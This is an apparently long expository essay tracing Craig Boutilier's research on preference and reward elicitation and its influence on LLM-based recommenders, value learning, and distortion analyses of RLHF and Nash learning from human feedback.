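Language models let people tell a recommender what they want in their own words, but developers have few public records of such conversations to train on. Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, again including Boutilier, used ratings from the website MovieLens to generate 100,000 such conversations about films (*Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*, 2025).

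Like the Bayesian programs of the early 2000s, the recommender in these conversations updates a probability distribution over the user's weights after every reply. It can ask which of several films the user prefers, or whether they want something funnier or less violent than a given film. At each turn it finds the question with the highest EVOI, using gradients as Vendrov and colleagues did. If that EVOI reaches a threshold, it asks the question. Otherwise it recommends a few films, and the user can accept a recommendation, or reject it and say what is wrong with it.

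The simulated user has a fixed set of weights, hidden from the recommender, that drives every reply. In one example, the recommender asks whether the user wants something more romantic than *My Best Friend's Wedding*, and the user wants something less romantic. It suggests *The Basketball Diaries* and *Hot Shots!*, and the user asks for something less serious than the first. After one more question, the user accepts *How the Grinch Stole Christmas!*

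A simple program first writes each exchange in stock phrases, and a language model then rewrites it to sound natural. The language model doesn't decide what the user wants, because a model that merely plays a character can contradict itself during a conversation. Human raters found the rewritten dialogues more natural, fluent, factual and consistent than the stock phrases, which are an easy baseline to beat.

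The recommendation step makes less use of the 2010 result than it could. The program samples one possible set of tastes from its belief about the user and shows the films that best match it. If the user's actual tastes are different, they may like none of the films.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues let the language model choose the questions itself. They started with written profiles of MovieLens users, which listed preferences such as favourite genres and directors. A large model (Gemini 2.0) ordered the entries from general to specific and wrote a question for each. The team then deleted the entries one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. For each deletion, a smaller model (the 7-billion-parameter Gemma) was given the remaining profile and trained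 to ask the question that would restore the missing entry. Because the questions restore entries in the reverse order of deletion, the model learns to begin with genres and work towards directors.

After training, the model recovered more of the profiles when another language model answered its questions from the full profile. The method differs markedly from Boutilier's earlier work because it doesn't use EVOI and it rewards the model for recovering the whole profile, whereas he started from the idea that a good decision usually needs much less information.

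Researchers elsewhere have cited both approaches. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) cite Vendrov and colleagues among Bayesian methods that ask too narrow a range of questions, and Montazeralghaem and colleagues among language-model methods. They object that a language model working alone has no explicit measure of its uncertainty about the user. Their own system, tested on simulated investors choosing portfolios, keeps a probability distribution over utility weights and uses a language model to phrase questions and interpret free text. This resembles the design of Ryu and colleagues, but Tiwari and colleagues say they adapted their question selection from another system, OPEN, which chooses questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the ranking of options rather than by EVOI. The citations show that they knew the Google work, but are only weak evidence that they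 built on it.

### When people don't yet know what they want

The methods described so far assume that users already have preferences for the software to discover. Someone buying their first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth (how deep the tread is), so asking which depth they prefer is useless. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that software should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. In their model, a question is enough for a feature like price. For other features, the shopper needs to see examples, and some technical ones, such as the difference between two fabrics, need an explanation.

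They tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation of at least one of ten features. Participants could then state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

The team also built a benchmark, CoShop, in which a language model talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns about clothes, films or books and then recommends five items. The model succeeds only if the shopper, using the preferences formed by then, picks the right item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it had the full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to rely on the conversation. In conversation, none of the five models tested scored above 56% in any domain. Newer models have since surpassed these five and may do better.

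Boutilier had already considered the objection that people often construct preferences while deciding. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, accept this point and call the assumption of a true utility function "a methodological convenience". They reply that software still has to uncover the preferences, however people formed them.

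That reply works for CoShop, where each shopper has a fixed target item from the start and the conversation only changes how many of its features they can judge. One-step EVOI would still handle the task badly, because an explanation gives the software no information about the user. Its EVOI is therefore zero, and the program would never give one, even if it would help the user answer the next question. The ring of six outcomes posed the same problem in 2002, and Boutilier's solution of planning several steps ahead would help here too. A POMDP could also model how an explanation changes what the user knows.

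The reply is weaker if two different explanations would leave the same person with different preferences. In that case, no single utility function can be used to measure regret or the value of a question, and the software's explanation partly determines what the person will want.

Saracay and colleagues argue from psychology and information economics, without mentioning Boutilier. Carlos Guestrin wrote a paper with Boutilier in 2002, but it was about planning in MDPs, so it is poor evidence of a link.

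### What people know about their own taste

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of MovieLens, is more encouraging about the value of asking users. It used data from a prompt that asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. The researchers compared the members' guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with those of recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings.

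| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of a member's films in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 72% |
| Trained recommenders | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 56% |

Adding the member's guess to all the information available to the recommenders cut the mean squared error by 26%. But the difference in ordering between members and the trained recommenders was not statistically significant, and the recommenders did as well or better on old films with many ratings. The 551 cases are also a small, selective sample of the 26,020 guesses, because people mostly rate films they chose to watch.

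The study supports Boutilier's view that software should ask users about their preferences, since people know things about their taste that their past behaviour doesn't reveal. It gives less support to his way of using the answers. His programs treat an answer about one item as evidence about the user's weights, and so about every other item. In this study, a member's earlier guesses about other films did not detectably improve the prediction, even when the researchers counted guesses about similar films more heavily. That may be because MovieLens already had many of these members' ratings, so the finding is weak evidence about new users, for whom YouTube Music designed its questions.

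Chen and colleagues' study tests Boutilier's assumptions, but it isn't evidence of his influence, because their review of how recommenders ask for preferences doesn't mention him. Members ignored 98.8% of the study's three million prompts. Boutilier's 2002 model includes a small penalty for each question, but its simulated user always replies.

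## Has his work shaped research on value learning?

Boutilier and Kevin Regan studied how to find out which reward function a person wants a program to pursue. This is a central problem in value learning, and they worked on it well before it became a common topic in AI safety. Some later AI safety research resembles their work, but there is little evidence that their work influenced it. A 2012 paper on voting by Boutilier and five co-authors has a clearer connection to value learning, because researchers who study how language models learn from human feedback cite it.

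### Eliciting a reward function

In most research on reinforcement learning, the program is given its rewards. Regan and Boutilier call this "a convenient fiction" in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2009). Unless there is an objective score, the reward function describes what a particular user wants, so someone has to ask that user. They give three reasons why this is hard. First, people struggle to put exact numbers on how much they like things. Second, a Markov decision process needs such a number for every combination of state and action. Third, people can confuse the reward of a state with the value of what it leads to, as when a commuter says that standing at a bus stop is good because the bus goes home. Their method addresses the first two problems but not the third.

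The aim is to find a good policy (a rule that specifies what to do in each state) without learning the whole reward function. They describe a policy f by how often it is expected to take each action in each state, counting later visits for less. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards r and adding up gives the policy's value, r·f. Minimax regret, which Boutilier had used for single choices, then takes three steps:

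R(f, r) = max over policies g of (r·g − r·f)

MR(f) = max over possible reward functions r of R(f, r)

MMR = min over policies f of MR(f)

The first line is the loss from following f if r is the true reward function. The other two lines work as in the laptop example, except that the adversary now picks a reward function and the software picks a policy.

There are too many policies and reward functions to check one by one, so the program starts the adversary with a short list of reward functions. It finds the best policy against that list, searches for the reward function that would make that policy look worst, adds it to the list and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. The search is slow, and exact answers were feasible only for small MDPs. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

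The program asks yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least b. As in the 2006 work, it sets b at the midpoint of the remaining range. To decide which reward to ask about, it multiplies the width of each range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's preferred policy, would collect that reward. Suppose one reward has a range of width 10 but neither policy collects it more than 0.1 times, while another has a range of width 2 and the current policy collects it 3 times. The scores are 1 and 6, so the program asks about the second. It never asks about a reward that neither policy collects, because the answer could not reduce regret.

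Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the program found a provably optimal policy in under 100 questions, with 67.8% of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remaining. The strategy of always halving the widest range, which had also done poorly in the car-rental test, reduced regret more slowly even though it left only 15.6% of the uncertainty.

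In a larger test, the program divided computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the 900 rewards. Another program chose questions in a similar way but maximised its worst-case reward instead, and its questions covered 68% of the rewards.

These are good results, but the simulated users never made mistakes, and real people would find many of the questions difficult. Regan and Boutilier suggested more natural questions for future work, including comparisons of trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

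### Did later researchers build on it?

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs on people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. This was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. The method clearly resembles the suggestion Regan and Boutilier made in passing, but the resemblance doesn't show that they influenced it.

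A closer match is *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, whose method also chooses questions about an unknown reward function. In their example, Alice is building a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's reward function until it picks the right flight from a training list, but forgets to include a penalty for overnight flights. The program then buys the wrong flight from another list.

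Their remedy is to show Alice a small set of candidate reward functions and ask which leads to the best choice on the training list. One candidate would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but choosing the second shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Like the earlier Bayesian programs, this one keeps a probability distribution over what the user wants, but it picks questions by information gain instead of EVOI.

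Regan and Boutilier ignore any reward that doesn't affect the decision in the MDP at hand, whereas Mindermann and colleagues try to reduce uncertainty about the whole reward function. That makes sense for Alice, because her program has to work with new lists of flights. The 67.8% of uncertainty that Regan and Boutilier could safely leave might matter a great deal if their policy had to work in another MDP.

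None of the 24 works that Mindermann and colleagues cite is by Boutilier or Regan. They credit their rule for choosing questions to a 2011 paper by Houlsby and others, and their method of updating on Alice's choice to *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They describe a 2017 paper by Sadigh and others on choosing which trajectories to compare as the most similar to their own. A missing citation doesn't rule out indirect influence, and one reference list is a small sample. A fuller test would also count citations of Boutilier's work in the best-known papers on reward learning, such as Christiano's.

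Regan and Boutilier drew on value learning. They cite Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, and suggest using observed behaviour to narrow down the possible rewards. Mindermann and colleagues cite the same paper, so a common source explains at least part of the resemblance. Delage and Mannor had already elicited rewards in a 2007 paper that Regan and Boutilier cite, choosing questions by their approximate expected value of information.

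### Voting when utilities are hidden

Voting is one link between Boutilier's work and research on value learning. Even after software has elicited each person's preferences, it may still have to make one decision for all of them. Often it has only their rankings, which, like CP-nets, don't show how strongly each person feels.

Suppose 100 people choose between a and b. For 51 of them, a is worth 0.51 and b is worth 0.49. For the other 49, a is worth nothing and b is worth 1. Majority rule picks a, which has a total utility of 26.01, though b has a total of 73.99, or 2.84 times as much.

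Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. For this vote, it is 2.92, slightly higher than 2.84. If each person's utilities must fit their vote and add up to 1, the worst case occurs when the 51 are almost indifferent, with utilities of about 0.5 for each option. Picking b would raise the worst case to 3.08. Tossing a coin would lower it to 1.51, because the expected total is then 50 whatever the true utilities are.

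Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006. Procaccia then worked with Boutilier, Caragiannis, Tyler Lu and others on rules that use chance in this way. Their paper *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (2012) proved that with m options, even the best such rule has a distortion that grows at least as fast as √m for some sets of rankings.

An example with 100 options and 100 voters shows why. The voters form ten groups of ten, and each group ranks a different option first. Any rule must choose at least one of these ten favourites with probability 0.1 or less. If the group that ranks that favourite first values it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90 voters value every option at 0.01, the favourite has a total utility of 10.9 and every other option has 0.9. The rule's average total utility is then at most 0.1 × 10.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.9, and the favourite's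 is 5.7 times that.

Boutilier and colleagues also designed a rule whose distortion is at most a constant times √m · log* m. The factor log* m is the number of times one must take the logarithm of m to reach 1 or below, which is at most 5 for any realistic number of options. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) removed this factor with a new rule. The best achievable distortion is much worse for rules that don't use chance, growing like m². *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) describes the general worst-case question as well understood and turns to calculating the exact distortion of particular rules.

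The 2012 paper also considers cases where something is known about the voters' utilities. If utilities are spread evenly over an interval, the best rule on average is the Borda count, which, with m options, gives an option m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on. In the worst case, though, the Borda count can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose three voters choosing among four options have different favourites and all rank b second, and each of the other options is ranked third once and last once. Then b wins with six points to four for each of the others, even if every voter gets nothing from any option but their favourite.

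Boutilier and colleagues wanted to build systems that make recommendations to groups. They called their worst-case model "certainly the least practical of our three models", but it is the one researchers later adopted for language models. All three models assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's and that the goal is to maximize total utility, though they acknowledge that neither assumption holds in every setting.

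### Distortion in language models

RLHF usually fits a single reward model to comparisons from many people, as if they all had the same tastes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much average utility this can lose when tastes differ. They say they adapted distortion from social choice theory, citing Procaccia and Rosenschein's paper, the 2012 paper Boutilier co-wrote and a 2021 survey. They cite the 2012 paper again for the √m bound, which they use as a point of comparison. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang did not work on the 2012 paper, so these citations are explicit evidence that they drew on Boutilier's research. His contribution was shared with coauthors and built on an existing idea, which the 2012 paper credits to Procaccia and Rosenschein.

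Gölz and colleagues changed the model in two ways. In the 2012 model, a person who slightly prefers a always ranks it first. In theirs, people choose with some randomness, and someone with utilities u(x) and u(y) picks x with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a higher β means more reliable choices. At β = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99.3% of the time.

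This randomness helps because people who are nearly indifferent split their votes. In the vote between a and b with β = 5, 51 people slightly prefer a, but each votes for it only 52.5% of the time. The better option, b, is therefore expected to win by about 73 votes to 27. For the same reason, the distortion bounds no longer have to grow with the number of options.

The other change limits how far training can move a model from a reference model, usually the original one. Developers often set this limit using the KL divergence between the probabilities the two models assign to their answers.

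Some loss is unavoidable. With one comparison per person, the best distortion that any method can guarantee for every β is

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

or about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. To see where the loss comes from, take β = 5 and suppose that about 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from every answer except a, which gives them nothing. The few strong preferences for a and the many weak ones against it cancel out, so every answer wins half its comparisons. The average utility of a is about 2.5 times that of the others, but if there are many answers, no method can find it more reliably than by guessing, however many people it asks.

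Nash learning from human feedback, a proposed alternative to RLHF, achieves this minimum. It doesn't fit a reward. It looks for a model whose answers people would choose at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model. RLHF does worse:

| Method | Distortion with no limit on change | Distortion with a limit on change |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
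| RLHF | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

With no limit, RLHF chooses the answer with the highest Borda score, which is the share of its comparisons that the answer wins. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the upper bound on the Borda count's distortion to exactly twice the unavoidable minimum when voters submit full rankings. At β = 10, the bound falls from about 25 to about 10.

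### Is RLHF as bad as that?

The exponential result depends on an unusual example. Take β = 10 and three answers, a, b and c. For 0.016% of users, b has a utility of 1 and the other two have none. For everyone else, c has a utility of 1, a has 0.1 and b has none. The training data compares a and b almost exclusively with c, and both nearly always lose. But b wins slightly more often than a because of the minority who prefer it, so RLHF gives it a higher reward. The reference model almost never produces c, and the limit on change prevents RLHF from switching to it. RLHF therefore ends up producing b, although a's average utility is over 600 times b's.

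In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch in examples like this, where c is common in the comparisons but rare in the reference model's answers. They analysed a version of RLHF that caps the rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows like β × B, ignoring smaller factors. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the mismatch, so a tenfold larger mismatch adds about 2.3 to B. When there is no mismatch, RLHF matches the best possible distortion up to a constant factor.

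The two papers disagree less than the second one's subtitle, *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, suggests. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both, and the 2025 paper had already pointed out that its example relies on a mismatch and left open what happens without one. The reply makes a good case that disagreement among users doesn't by itself cause exponential losses. How much RLHF loses in practice then depends on where developers get their comparisons. The mismatch should be small if people compare the reference model's answers, but it could be large if developers reuse comparisons collected for a different model.

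Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey this field and present Nash learning's guarantee as the best possible for this kind of feedback. They also question whether average utility is the right goal. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest, but the first might rank higher on a fairer measure. One comparison per person isn't enough to tell which answer ranks higher on such a measure, but two can be enough under some conditions.

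The survey cites the 2012 paper, alongside Procaccia and Rosenschein's, as a source for the concept of distortion. Its 145 references include nothing else by Boutilier, not even his research on eliciting rewards, though a survey of social choice has less reason to cite that research. Procaccia co-wrote both the survey and the 2012 paper, so this citation is weaker evidence of independent influence than the one by Gölz and colleagues. Procaccia has also written with Gölz on other uses of social choice in AI, which makes him a more direct link between the two fields than Boutilier.

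*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the idea to models that know something about their users. If half of users want one answer and half want another, any single policy satisfies half of them on average, but a model that can tell the groups apart can satisfy everyone. The paper's method achieves the best possible worst-case bound for many overlapping groups at once. Brodkey and colleagues tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-off group, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst case at high values of β. Any influence of the 2012 paper here is indirect, because Brodkey and colleagues take their definition of distortion from Gölz and colleagues.
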